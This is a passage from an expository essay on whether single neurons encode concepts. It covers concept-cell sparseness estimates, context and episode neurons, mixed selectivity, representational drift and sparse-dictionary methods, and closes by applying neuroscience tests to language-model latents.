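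Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues based an estimate on this argument in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*. They analysed 1,425 units from 34 sessions, which averaged about 42 units and 88 pictures each.

Suppose a patient can recognise 20,000 things and each neuron responds to exactly one. The chance that a neuron's concept is among 88 random pictures is 88/20,000, or 0.44%. With 42 units per session, researchers should find about one responsive unit every five or six sessions. They actually found an average of 7.9 per session.

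If each unit responds to any given picture with probability a, the chance that it responds to at least one of 88 pictures is 1 − (1 − a)⁸⁸. Setting this equal to 7.9 of 42 units, or about 19%, gives a value for a of roughly 0.24%. At that rate, a unit would respond to nearly 50 of the 20,000 things.

Waydo and colleagues used a more careful version that also shows how uncertain the answer is. They started by treating every value of a from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If a neuron responds to s out of S pictures, the probability of each value then becomes proportional to

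aˢ(1 − a)^(S − s).

If a neuron responds to one picture in 100, the most likely value of its sparseness a, the fraction of all pictures it would respond to, is 1%. But 0.2% and 3% are each about 40% as likely as 1%, so one neuron's responses give only a rough estimate of a. The researchers therefore combined the units within each session, using the number of pictures that activated any of them, and averaged the results over sessions. The mean estimate of a was 0.54%, and the most likely value was 0.23%.

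An adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 different objects, by an earlier estimate. If a is 0.54%, each neuron responds to between 50 and 150 of them, and a typical picture would activate about five million of the roughly one billion neurons in the medial temporal lobes. This code is very sparse, but it is far from having one neuron per concept or one concept per neuron.

Lowering the threshold for a response from five standard deviations to three raises the estimate to 1.2%. The estimate also depends on the pictures, which showed things the patients knew. Familiar things probably activate more neurons than unfamiliar ones do. Waydo and colleagues also acknowledge that these neurons might keep track of recent or familiar items instead of storing identities. If the brain tracks only a few hundred items at a time, each neuron might respond to just one or a few of them.

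Their model assumes that all neurons are equally sparse, and their data cast doubt on this. With a at 0.54%, the model predicts that 17.9 pictures per session will activate at least one unit, close to the 16.4 they observed. But it also predicts 15.9 responsive units, twice the 7.9 they found. About the same number of responses came from half as many units, so some units must respond to far more pictures than others.

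### A mostly silent population

Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, examined how many pictures each of 1,194 hippocampal units responded to, using published recordings from sessions with about 97 pictures each. The table compares those counts with the expected numbers, calculated here from the rounded parameters of their two best fits.

| Pictures a unit responded to | Observed units | If all units are equally sparse | If there are two populations |
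|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,019 | 925 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 113 | 236 | 113 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 23 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 or more | 15 | 0 | 18 |

A single level of sparseness cannot explain why so many units never responded while others responded to three or more pictures. A model with two groups of units fits better. In this model, 6% of units respond to about 2.6% of pictures, and the other 94% respond to about 0.1%. The small group produces roughly 60% of all responses. Most units that responded exactly once belong to the large group, but more than 90% of that group never responded. The cells that researchers describe in detail are therefore very unusual.

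About two-thirds of the recorded units probably contained more than one neuron. When Magyar and Collins assumed that each of these units contained two, their estimate of the share of pictures that a neuron in the quiet majority responds to fell to 0.06%. At that rate, a neuron would still respond to 12 of 20,000 recognisable things.

They consider 20,000 much too low, because a brain also stores memories of particular events, and they suggest that the total could be a million. They also point out that a picture can bring related concepts to mind. On average,

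sparseness = (concepts active at once × concepts per cell) / total concepts.

A million concepts multiplied by a sparseness of 0.06% gives 600. If a photograph activated 20 related concepts, each cell would help represent 30 concepts. For each cell to represent only one, each photograph would have to activate 600.

The Jennifer Aniston unit shows why the two numbers are hard to separate. Researchers later found that it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in a television series. The cell might represent both actresses, or one thing that either of them calls to mind, such as the series or a memory of watching it.

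The two-population model fits the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex well and the parahippocampal cortex poorly. It shows that neurons differ greatly in sparseness, but not that there are exactly two kinds. A continuous range of sparseness might fit the data equally well, and Magyar and Collins describe the model as an approximation. A neuron's group may also depend on the stimuli used, since a cell that doesn't respond to pictures of celebrities might respond readily to tunes.

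### Whether context changes the response

A cell that stands for a person should respond to that person in any setting. But in rodents and monkeys, hippocampal neurons often change their responses when the surroundings or the task change. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) used short stories to test whether human neurons also respond differently when the context changes.

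In each session, the researchers chose two people, or sometimes two places, at least one of which had activated a unit during screening. They then wrote two stories about each. Every story had four pictures, each with a sentence, that gave the time, the place, the person and what happened. In one story, the narrator meets the actor Jackie Chan at the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas. Patients learned and retold the stories 10 to 15 times.

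Of 737 units, 33 responded more to one of the two identities than to the other. Only one of the 33 also responded differently to the two stories about its preferred identity. The researchers could analyse 22 of the 33 during the retelling, when patients saw only a picture that indicated the time. Sixteen again responded differently to the two identities, and none responded differently to the stories. Activity rose before the patient said the name, so the units were not just responding to its sound.

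A decoder using all the recorded units identified the person or place 84% of the time and the story 46% of the time; chance was 50% for both. When it had to choose among all four stories, it was right 39% of the time. A decoder that identified the person or place 84% of the time and then guessed between the two matching stories would be right 42% of the time, so there was no sign of information about the story.

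The gap between 84% and 46% exaggerates the difference, because Rey and colleagues chose identities that activated the units but did not choose stories that way. The 704 units that did not distinguish the identities provide a fairer test, and none of them distinguished the stories while the patients were learning. At the 1% level, chance should have produced about seven positive results, so the test was probably stricter than that level implies and may have missed weak effects. But in a separate test, responses to the two stories were statistically equivalent in at least 95% of the cases without a significant difference.

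In the next experiment, the context changed what patients had to do. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,109 neurons in 16 patients for *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*. Each trial began with one of five questions, such as "Bigger?" or "Last seen in real life?". The patient then saw two pictures from a set of four and chose the one that best answered the question.

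While a picture was on the screen, 597 neurons fired differently depending on which picture it was, and 200 fired differently depending on which question the patient was answering. Seventy-three neurons did both. For example, one responded only to a hamburger, but more strongly if the question was when the patient had last seen one. Only 50 neurons (1.6% of the total) responded to particular combinations of picture and question, such as a train when the question was about brightness, though this is far more than the three or so expected by chance.

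Most picture neurons therefore kept their preference whatever the question was, and many question neurons kept theirs whatever the picture was. A decoder trained to identify the question from activity during some pictures could also identify it during others, with 76% accuracy compared with 20% by chance. The brain can apparently represent "the hamburger, in answer to this question" by activating two kinds of neurons together. In terms of the earlier table of cars and balls, this resembles a sparse code by feature more than a code with one unit for each combination.

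Bausch and colleagues also found signs of how the two kinds of neurons might become linked. During the task, spikes from picture neurons in the entorhinal cortex tended to precede spikes from question neurons in the hippocampus by about 40 milliseconds. This pattern was absent before the experiment and persisted afterwards. But the finding comes from only 40 pairs of neurons in four patients, and the pattern was significant in only three of six sessions.

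Decoders identified both the picture and the question more accurately on trials that patients answered correctly, which suggests that the activity matters for the task. But the experiment did not alter the activity, so it cannot establish whether the brain uses it. Bausch and colleagues propose electrically stimulating the question neurons while patients view the pictures, which should disrupt the patients' choices if the brain relies on those neurons.

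### Neurons for single episodes

Kolibius, Roux and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans*. In their first experiment, patients imagined a scene that combined a picture of an animal with two other pictures of faces or places. They later saw the animal again and tried to recall the other two pictures. They learned and recalled each scene only once.

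The researchers looked for neurons that fired unusually strongly for the same scene during both learning and recall. They excluded neurons that responded as soon as the animal first appeared, since these could be concept cells for the animal. Of 585 neurons in the hippocampus, 136 met both criteria, and most of these responded to only one scene. A second experiment excluded concept cells more reliably by testing the neurons separately with repeated pictures, and 38 of 216 neurons still qualified.

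These numbers can't be compared with the 50 combination neurons that Bausch and colleagues found. Each neuron has more chances to pass the test when a patient learns more scenes, and Kolibius and colleagues say that the proportion cannot measure how sparse the code is. Some neurons also pass when the data are shuffled, so although the totals in both experiments were significantly higher than chance, they don't show that each of the 136 neurons represents an episode.

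The link to memory is also uncertain. If these neurons store episodes, they should be rarer for scenes that patients forgot. After adjusting for the smaller number of forgotten scenes, the researchers found no significant difference.

Rey and colleagues (2025) object to designs with only one learning trial and one recall trial per scene, because researchers can't check whether a neuron would respond to the same scene again. But in their own design, a patient hears and retells a story at least ten times. By then the story is hardly a single episode, so an experiment like theirs might miss neurons that mark one-off events.

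Both kinds of neurons could exist in the same hippocampus. The evidence is stronger for cells that keep their preference across contexts, because those cells responded reliably over many trials.

### Visual neighbours instead of concepts

The estimates of 50 to 150 things per neuron don't show what those things have in common. In *A neuronal code for object representation and memory*, Cao, Brunner and colleagues (2025) propose that the things a neuron responds to often look alike. They showed 15 patients 500 photographs, ten from each of 50 categories, without first checking which ones activated the neurons. They analysed the 874 neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus that fired more than 0.15 times per second on average.

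To measure how similar the photographs were, the researchers ran them through ResNet, an artificial network trained to recognise objects, and used the network's features to arrange them on a two-dimensional map, with similar photographs close together. They then looked for neurons that responded mainly to photographs in one region of the map, much as a V1 neuron responds mainly to stimuli in one part of the visual field. They call this region-based coding. In the axis coding of inferotemporal cortex, by contrast, a neuron's firing rises steadily along one direction in feature space.

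They found 89 such neurons, about twice as many as expected by chance. An average region contained about 22 photographs from five or six categories.

A separate analysis, which did not use the map, identified 121 neurons that preferred certain categories. Of these, 39 responded to one category and 82 to several. For 45 of the 82, the preferred categories lay together in one region of the map. So roughly a third of the 121 neurons looked like cells for one category, a third looked like cells for a group of similar categories, and a third responded to categories far apart on the map.

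One photograph shows how the two readings can differ. It belonged to the category "apple" but showed a room with pictures of apples, and it was among the chairs on the map. A neuron that responded to chairs also responded to this photograph. That response would be a mistake if the neuron stood for the concept "chair", but it makes sense if the neuron responds to anything that looks like a typical photograph of a chair.

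Visual similarity cannot be the whole explanation, because it doesn't explain why a neuron responds to Halle Berry's written name or account for the 37 neurons whose categories did not lie together on the map. The map is also not purely visual. ResNet learned to sort photographs into named categories, so its features partly reflect which objects people group together. A region of its map might therefore correspond to a broad concept.

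In *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to build the map from brain activity. They used electrodes that measure the combined activity of many neurons to record from the ventral temporal cortex, which processes the appearance of objects and sends signals to the medial temporal lobe. In the fusiform gyrus, part of this cortex, more than 40% of the sites that responded to pictures had responses that varied along an axis of visual features, whereas few sites in the medial temporal lobe did. The researchers combined the cortical axes into a new map and found that single neurons in the medial temporal lobe responded to pictures that fell within particular regions of it.

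This is a plausible account of how a dense code becomes a sparse one, in which the visual cortex represents objects along the axes of a space and neurons in the medial temporal lobe respond to objects in small regions of that space. The test is not fully independent of the earlier one, because Cao and colleagues used an artificial network's features to find the cortical axes. They now describe the objects in a region as similar in both appearance and meaning, which is closer to the concept-cell view.

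The photographs showed categories such as chairs and apples but didn't include different pictures of one known person, so they can't show whether a cell that responds to Jackie Chan is a region cell with a very small region. A good test would include people who look alike but have no connection, and people who look different but often appear together. Region-based coding predicts that a neuron will respond to both lookalikes, while the response to Lisa Kudrow suggests that some neurons will respond to two people who often appear together.

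### What the choice of pictures hides

Most of these experiments tested responses to people or things that had already activated a neuron. This is sensible when a patient has only half an hour for testing, but it makes neurons look more selective than they are.

Suppose a neuron responds to 100 of the 20,000 things a patient knows. If one of 94 screening pictures activates it, there is a 63% chance that none of the other 93 does. A testing session like those in 2005 then concentrates on about 14 people or objects, and there is a 94% chance that the neuron responds to none of the other 13. Seven new photographs of the same actress can show that the neuron responds to her in different clothes and poses, but they can't show what the other 99 things are.

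Screening also affects how many neurons of each kind an experiment finds. By Waydo and colleagues' estimate, four random pictures should activate about 2% of neurons. In the 2026 experiment by Bausch and colleagues, 19% of neurons distinguished between the four selected pictures. The two studies used different criteria, but selecting the pictures probably explains much of the difference. Bausch and colleagues acknowledge that the selection inflated the number of picture neurons.

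The researchers argue that selecting pictures through screening did not create the neurons' insensitivity to context. That seems right for the neurons they found, but the selection may have missed others. A neuron that responds to a train only when someone asks about brightness would not have responded during screening, which included no such questions, so its picture would have entered the experiment only by chance. The count of 50 combination neurons is therefore probably too low relative to the 597 picture neurons.

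A fixed set of pictures avoids this problem but can introduce the opposite bias. Cao and colleagues excluded neurons that fired less than 0.15 times per second, which removed 330 of the 1,204 recorded in the first study. The Jennifer Aniston unit fired about 0.03 times per second when nothing activated it, so an experiment without pictures of her would probably exclude such a cell. The remaining cells respond to more of the pictures or fire a lot regardless.

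Whether a neuron counts as a "concept cell" depends on the threshold. In their second experiment, Kolibius and colleagues counted 58 of 216 neurons as possible concept cells with a strict criterion and 155 with a loose one. The loose criterion did not correct for testing each neuron on about 109 pictures, so many of the additional cells were probably false positives.

As Földiák warned, all of these counts may miss the most selective neurons. Waydo and colleagues note that in one part of the hippocampus, as many as 120 to 140 neurons can lie within range of a four-wire electrode, but researchers typically identify one to five. Researchers can avoid choosing pictures to suit particular cells by playing a film and decoding its characters from all the recorded neurons, but this still misses the neurons that stay silent.

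## What populations encode that single neurons do not

### Characters in a film

Researchers played the 83-minute film *500 Days of Summer* to 29 patients with electrodes in the medial temporal lobe and recorded 2,286 units, without first picking scenes or characters to suit particular units. They labelled each frame for three main characters (Summer, Tom and McKenzie), for indoor or outdoor settings, and for changes of scene or camera angle.

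Few single neurons tracked the characters. Only 46 changed their firing when Summer came back into view. For most neurons, spike count predicted whether she was on screen little better than chance. Cuts had a much larger effect. In the parahippocampal cortex, 193 of 373 neurons responded to a change of camera angle.

This scarcity does not count against concept cells, because Waydo and colleagues estimate that any one familiar thing activates about 0.54% of neurons, which would be about 12 of the 2,286.

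The researchers then trained an artificial network to label each frame from the activity of all the neurons together, from 0.8 seconds before the frame to 0.8 seconds after it. They measured success with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect labels. The network scored 0.36 for whether anyone was visible, 0.31 for indoor or outdoor settings, and between 0.23 and 0.32 for the three characters. It scored 0.20 for scene changes and 0.18 for camera changes. One of the characters, Summer, is on screen in about half the frames, so the network's score of 0.31 for her means it labelled roughly two frames in three correctly.

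The information about Summer did not depend on the 46 neurons, since a network trained without them did about as well as one trained on the whole population. Still, a network trained on only those 46 did better than one trained on the same number drawn at random from the rest. For camera changes, leaving out the responsive neurons lowered the score considerably.

These scores depend heavily on how the researchers divided the film into training and test frames. The score for Summer was 0.99 when they assigned frames at random, but 0.31 when they left at least 32 seconds between training and test frames. Neighbouring frames look alike, and the stretches of brain activity around them overlap, so a decoder tested on a frame next to one it was trained on can succeed by matching the moment in the film, without any information about Summer. Choosing the 150 most useful neurons with data that overlapped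 the test frames also leaked information about those frames, and raised her score to 0.52.

Even 0.31 overstates what this method would get from one brain, because the researchers pooled neurons from all 29 patients. No single patient's neurons matched the pooled score, and for some patients the score for Summer was close to zero. A decoder also does not show what the neurons represent. Summer's scenes may differ from the others in mood, music or setting, and neurons that responded to any of these would help predict when she is on screen.

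### Why a reader needs neurons that combine variables

Information spread over many neurons is harder for experimenters to study, but there is a computational reason for neurons to respond to combinations of variables. The example of the red and yellow cars and balls shows why.

Suppose an animal gets a reward for choosing a red ball or a yellow car, but nothing for a red car or a yellow ball. The object must be red or a car, but not both, which logicians call an exclusive-or rule. Suppose the brain has one unit each for red, yellow, car and ball, and a neuron further on acts as a linear readout, meaning that it adds up their activity with fixed weights and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold.

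No choice of weights works. Together, the red ball and the yellow car switch on each of the four units once, so their two sums add up to the total of all four weights. The same is true of the red car and the yellow ball. For both rewarded objects to exceed the threshold, this total must be more than twice the threshold, but for both unrewarded objects to stay at or below the threshold, the total must be at most twice the threshold.

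One more unit solves the problem, provided that it responds only to the red car.

| Object | Red (weight 1) | Car (weight 1) | Red car (weight −2) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red ball | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| yellow car | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| red car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| yellow ball | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of one half, the readout now fires for all the rewarded objects and no others. The new unit has nonlinear mixed selectivity, because its response to a red car is not the sum of a response to red and a response to cars. A unit that only added redness and "carness" would not have helped, because the readout would still be applying its threshold to a weighted sum of the two.

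A readout can divide four objects in 16 ways into those that make it fire and those that don't. The pure units allow 14 of these divisions, and adding the extra unit allows all 16. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) explain the general point using dimensionality, the number of independent directions in which a population's activity varies. Highly specialised neurons produce low dimensionality, which prevents a linear readout from producing many of the responses that depend on several variables.

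### Mixed selectivity in monkeys

Researchers recorded neurons in two monkeys during two memory tasks. In both tasks, the monkeys saw two different objects from a set of four, one after the other, and had to remember the objects and their order. In some blocks of trials they then had to recognise the sequence, and in others they had to recall it by looking at the two objects in the right order. Four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two tasks made 24 conditions.

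Researchers analysed 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and working memory. Many responded in ways that no single variable explains. For example, one neuron fired mainly when either of two objects came second, but only in the recall task and only after a particular first object.

The 24 conditions can be split into two groups in 2²⁴ ways, or almost 17 million. The researchers estimated how many of these splits a linear readout could make while the monkeys held both objects in memory. Simulated neurons that each followed one variable gave fewer than eight dimensions, which corresponds to fewer than 256 splits. For the real responses, the number of splits approached the maximum. This required more than the 237 recorded neurons, so the researchers created extra ones by swapping object labels in the recordings. The result therefore assumes that a larger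 sample would contain more neurons with similarly varied responses.

A population could also reach 24 dimensions if each condition had its own cell, as selective as a grandmother cell. The researchers ruled this out because the activity was too dense and the most selective responses contributed little to the dimensionality.

In another test, they added noise to the data so that no neuron's average response differed between the two tasks. The noise left the differences between individual conditions in place. A decoder could still tell which task the monkey was doing, especially late in the trial. An experimenter who compared each neuron's average rate in the two tasks would have concluded that no neuron carried this information.

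The monkeys' mistakes give some evidence that the mixing matters. When a monkey answered wrongly in the recall task, a decoder could identify both remembered objects as accurately as on correct trials, but the responses had fewer dimensions, and the loss came from their nonlinear part. This is closer to the use test than decoding alone because it links the combinations to behaviour. But nobody manipulated the neurons' activity, so a lapse of attention could have caused both the mistakes and the lost dimensions.

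### What mixing costs

Combination units make it harder to generalise for the same reason a local code does. If each combination has its own unit, nothing an animal learns about a red car carries over to a red ball.

In 2013 Omri Barak, Mattia Rigotti and Stefano Fusi studied model neurons that mix several sources of information through random connections. The share of inputs that each neuron responded to controlled the trade-off between telling similar cases apart and treating noisy versions of one case alike. The best share depended on the task, but it was close to 10% in all the realistic situations they analysed.

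This is a third argument for fairly sparse activity, after energy and noise, and like those two it doesn't require individual neurons to represent meaningful concepts. The neurons in Barak and colleagues' model receive random inputs, much as the fly's Kenyon cells do. An odour activates 5% to 10% of Kenyon cells.

### How often neurons form groups

Neurons recorded in prefrontal cortex during a memory task with 24 conditions might be unusual, because of either the region or the task. In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for specialised neurons in public recordings of about 14,000 neurons from 43 regions of mouse cortex. The mice turned a wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen. The image usually appeared on the left in some blocks of trials and on the right in others.

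Posani and colleagues estimated how strongly each neuron's activity followed eight variables, including the image's side and contrast, the mouse's choice, its whisker movements and the current block. These eight estimates place each neuron at a point in an eight-dimensional space. If neurons specialise, the points should form separate clusters. Because a clustering algorithm will find groups in any set of points, the researchers also ran it on artificial data with the same mean and correlations but no clusters.

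Only three of the regions with enough neurons to test showed more clustering than the artificial data: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and one part of the primary somatosensory cortex, which deals with touch. Clustering weakened and the number of dimensions grew from sensory regions towards those involved in decisions. Clustering limits the number of dimensions. If neurons formed ten perfect groups, each group would act as one large neuron, and the population could have no more than ten dimensions.

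A single cluster of neurons can also encode several variables. In the primary visual cortex, some clusters followed mainly whisker movements or the current block, but another combined the image's side, its contrast and the mouse's choice. An experimenter who showed only images would therefore have mislabelled some neurons even here, where neurons are most specialised.

When the researchers pooled neurons from the whole cortex, clusters reappeared, because regions differ in what they respond to. We can therefore infer something about a neuron's likely responses from its location, but within most regions neurons don't fall into types. "We're not saying that there are no specialized neurons," Fusi said in the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, calling them exceptions.

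This may not apply to every brain and every task. The eight-variable model explained on average only 16% of the variation in a neuron's activity. A neuron that follows one unmeasured variable can look mixed, as in Dorrell and colleagues' simulation with a third object unknown to the experimenter. Other groups have reported clusters in the orbitofrontal cortex of rodents. Fusi himself suggests, in The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, that neurons might respond differently in more emotional, realistic situations.

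In the same article, Liam Paninski attributes the many earlier reports of specialised cells to the use of single electrodes, with which experimenters can overlook quieter neighbouring neurons that respond to a range of stimuli. Földiák, by contrast, argued that such experiments miss the most selective neurons. Both could be right, since experimenters can overlook a neuron because it almost never fires or because its firing has no single clear cause.

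### Word meaning in the hippocampus

Concept cells are found in the human hippocampus and nearby regions, so recordings from mice turning a wheel provide only limited evidence about them. *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (Yan and Hayden, 2026) describes recordings of 498 hippocampal neurons in 15 patients who listened to 47 minutes of podcasts containing 7,346 words. The analysis covered the nouns.

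Individual neurons responded to words with little in common. The researchers broke the population's responses down into 13 "modules", each a different weighting of all the neurons, and compared the words that activated each module most. These words were closer in meaning than random words in only one module. In eight they were no closer than chance, and in four they were further apart.

Across the population, words with similar meanings tended to produce similar patterns of activity. The researchers used a language model to measure similarity of meaning, and the match improved as they included more neurons. It also confirmed an earlier result by Melissa Franch and colleagues. Oxford Talks' *The neural code for semantics during language comprehension* reports that activity in hundreds of hippocampal neurons matched language models that take a word's context into account better than it matched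 models that give each word one fixed meaning. As an exception to the general rule, words with very similar meanings sometimes had patterns that were further apart than expected, which may help keep the words from being confused.

Yan and Hayden compared the real neurons with simulated concept cells as sparse as Waydo and colleagues had estimated. The simulated cells showed almost no relation between distance and meaning. This rules out a population made up entirely of such cells, but a few real concept cells could easily go undetected among 498 neurons.

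The evidence that single neurons encode unrelated meanings has two weak points. The researchers illustrated each neuron's tuning with its responses to 50,000 nouns, but those responses are predictions from a model fitted to the podcasts. The podcasts also contained 7,346 words in 47 minutes, or about one every 0.4 seconds, so a neuron may still be responding to one word when the next begins. This overlap could make a selective neuron look less selective than it is, but it would not easily explain why four modules favoured words that were further apart in meaning than expected by chance.

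Another experiment seems to show the opposite. In *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024) recorded 287 neurons in the left prefrontal cortex of 13 people who listened to sentences during brain surgery. They sorted the words into nine domains, such as food, animals and actions, and found that 48 of the neurons responded selectively to at least one domain. Of the 19 selective neurons they analysed most fully, 16 responded to only one domain.

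Part of the disagreement may be about brain regions, and part is about what counts as selective. Jamali and colleagues used an index that is 1 for a neuron that responds to a single domain and 0 for one that responds equally to all domains. Five out of six neurons did not pass the test for selectivity, and the 19 that did averaged 0.32 on this index. So a "food neuron" in this experiment responds differently to food words than to other words by a statistically reliable amount, but it also fires for many words unrelated to food.

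Context affected the neurons in both experiments. When people heard the same words in random order, the selectivity index of the nine prefrontal neurons tested fell from 0.34 to 0.19. In the hippocampus, about a quarter of the neurons were related to meaning only in a model that let the preceding words change a neuron's tuning. By contrast, the cells that Rey and colleagues recorded responded to a person in the same way in two different, well-rehearsed stories.

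Concept cells take part in understanding language. *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* reports that cells selective for a particular noun became active again when the person read a pronoun that referred to that noun. The sound or look of a word does not easily explain why a cell would respond to "she" only when it refers to a particular woman. Yan and Hayden suggest that concept cells lie at one end of a continuum, and that experiments showing a few isolated pictures are more likely to find them.

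### When the tuning of single cells changes

In Yan and Hayden's data, each neuron's preferences also differed from one story to the next, in all 15 patients. The relations between words were more stable. For nouns that occurred in two stories, the distances between their neural patterns in one story correlated with the distances in the other at 0.21 on average, compared with about zero for mismatched words. This correlation is modest, although noise in the recordings would reduce it.

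*Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations* found that in people who speak both English and Spanish, a few neurons responded similarly to "earth" and "tierra", but most were tuned differently in the two languages. The distances between the population's responses to different words were nevertheless similar in both languages.

Preferences can also change when the surroundings stay the same, which neuroscientists call representational drift. In 2013 Yaniv Ziv and colleagues reported following thousands of hippocampal neurons for weeks in mice running in a familiar place. Only 15% to 25% of the cells that marked locations were the same on any two days. Those cells kept their preferred locations, which was enough to work out the mouse's position accurately. Yan and Hayden doubt that drift explains the changes between stories, because the changes were no larger when the stories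 were further apart in time.

In the earlier example of redness and size, every neuron's tuning can change while the population's structure stays the same. If neuron A drifts from size to (size + redness)/√2 and neuron B from redness to (size − redness)/√2, both neurons' original labels become wrong. But the distance between the patterns for any two objects stays the same, because the change only rotates and flips the code.

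The label on a single neuron therefore holds only for a certain period, and a half-hour session with a patient can't show how long. Drift is also a failure of the recovery test within one brain, because the same animal in the same place arrives at a different set of units. When Gerasimov and colleagues retrained sparse autoencoders, the individual latents were also unstable, but together they covered much the same subspace each time.

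But stable distances don't much help a neuron that reads the code. A neuron that once got redness from B alone would now receive a mixture, and it would have to change its connections to isolate redness again. This problem occurs in the part of the mouse brain that processes smells, where Carl Schoonover and colleagues (2021) trained a decoder on one day's responses to odours and found that it was close to chance about a month later. Either the brain keeps adjusting how it reads these neurons, or it relies on others that are more stable.

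### Sparse dictionaries for neural data

A sparse dictionary might recover variables that are spread over many neurons. Brain data are a good test of this because experimenters often know some of the variables in advance.

Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) came close to such a test in *Beyond Black Boxes*. They used POYO+, an artificial neural network (a transformer) that other researchers had trained on recordings from the visual cortex of 256 mice. It uses the neurons' activity to predict, among other things, which direction a striped pattern was moving and how fast the stripes passed. The team trained a sparse autoencoder with 192 latents on the 64 numbers that the transformer computes just before its answer. In the best version, 20 latents were active at a time.

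Passing the activity through the autoencoder lowered the transformer's accuracy only from about 45% to just over 40%. Guessing would give 12.5% for direction and 20% for speed. The latents were more selective than the transformer's own units. A typical latent responded to 40% of the combinations of direction and speed, while a typical unit responded to 90%. When the researchers switched off the latents for one direction, the transformer got worse mainly at recognising that direction.

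The latents did match variables that were known independently, but this is weaker evidence about the brain than it might seem. The autoencoder learned from the transformer's last stage before the answer, not from the recordings. Developers had trained the transformer to report direction and speed, so that stage was bound to contain both. A latent that responds to 40% of the combinations is also far from specific to one direction, and some increase in selectivity is guaranteed when only 20 of 192 latents can be active.

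The results for cell types are more surprising, because nobody had trained the transformer to report them. The recordings came from mice with different genetic markers, two of which pick out inhibitory neurons known as SST and VIP cells. Some latents were active mainly for one type. Switching off the latents for SST lowered the accuracy of identifying SST recordings from 73% to 56% and had no significant effect on VIP. Accuracy did not fall to chance, partly because other latents mixed the two types. The latents did recover real information about cell type, but a cell's genetic type is a property of the recording, not a variable that the mouse's brain represents.

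Two other methods use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood flow in small blocks of tissue, each containing many neurons. Zeng and Gallant, in *Disentangling Superpositions*, turned a language model's representations of words into sparse combinations of "concept atoms", then used these to predict brain activity in people listening to stories. The predictions were as good as those from the original representations and easier to interpret, and they let the researchers separate overlapping maps for time, space and number. However, the atoms came from the language model, so their clarity is not evidence that the brain has matching units.

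*Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* extracted its dimensions from people's brain responses to natural images. The dimensions included the categories that researchers already associate with particular areas, as well as some that may be new. This is the clearest of these examples of a method finding known variables in brain data without being given them. The method works at the scale of patches of cortex, where Posani and colleagues also found specialisation.

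For single neurons, the nearest equivalent is the 13 modules in Yan and Hayden's data, only one of which grouped words with related meanings. This is discouraging but hardly decisive, because with only 13 components for the hundreds of concepts in six stories, most components would have to mix concepts however the neurons worked. A fairer test would use an overcomplete dictionary and far more than 47 minutes of speech.

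### Can a dictionary separate what neurons mix?

Defenders of sparse dictionaries have a good argument that mixed selectivity shows only that single neurons are the wrong units. A variable can be spread over a thousand neurons and still have its own direction in their joint activity, and a dictionary is designed to find such directions. In the monkeys, for example, a linear decoder could identify the task and both objects almost perfectly.

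Yet successful decoding is weak support for this reply when a population has many dimensions. If a linear readout can make every possible split of the 24 conditions, it can separate the recognition task from the recall task, but it can also separate any 12 conditions chosen at random from the other 12. Decoding the task is then not evidence that the population encodes the task as a variable.

Sparse dictionary learning might even produce the wrong units here. Ten atoms would cover the variables (four for the first object, four for the second and two for the task), with three active in each condition, but they could not reproduce the nonlinear part of the responses. A dictionary of 24 atoms, one for each condition, could reproduce the average responses exactly with one active atom at a time. It would be sparser and more accurate but contain no unit for any of the variables. Leask and colleagues'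 "blue square" latent is a smaller example of the same outcome.

Researchers can test whether a variable has the same direction in population activity across different circumstances by training a decoder on some conditions and trying it on others. If a decoder that has learned to tell red from yellow cars also works for balls, the population has something like a direction for colour. Walters (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and pre-frontal cortex*, summarises work by Silvia Bernardi and colleagues, who found that the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex both represent task variables in an abstract form that supports this kind of generalisation. Courellis (2025) lists related work on human hippocampal neurons, in which abstract representations emerged while people drew inferences. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables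 generalization across spatial position*, extend the idea to where things are and where people look.

These results are compatible with mixed selectivity, because a population can generalise across objects and also encode combinations of features, each to some degree. Suppose colour and shape each have a strong, consistent effect on activity, and particular combinations add a weak effect. A colour decoder trained on cars will then work fairly well on balls, and a readout with larger weights on the weak part can still solve the exclusive-or problem. A dictionary with a moderate number of atoms would probably find colour and shape, since they account for most of the activity.

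Sparse coding may not find a variable even if it has a consistent direction. A sparsity penalty mainly isolates variables that are usually absent, and many of the variables in these experiments are always present. For example, a monkey is doing one of the two tasks on every trial, and a mouse always has some running speed.

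## How artificial features fare on the tests used for neurons

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, but researchers can test latents in much the same ways as neuroscientists test neurons. They can look for instances of a concept that a latent misses, rule out chance, search other systems for a similar unit, and change the latent's activity to see what happens.

### Instances that a latent misses

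Quian Quiroga and colleagues needed several different pictures of Jennifer Aniston to show that a neuron responded to her and not to one photograph. People usually name a latent by starting from its responses instead, describing what the texts that activate it most have in common. This can show that the latent rarely responds to anything else, but not how often it fails to activate on texts that contain the concept.

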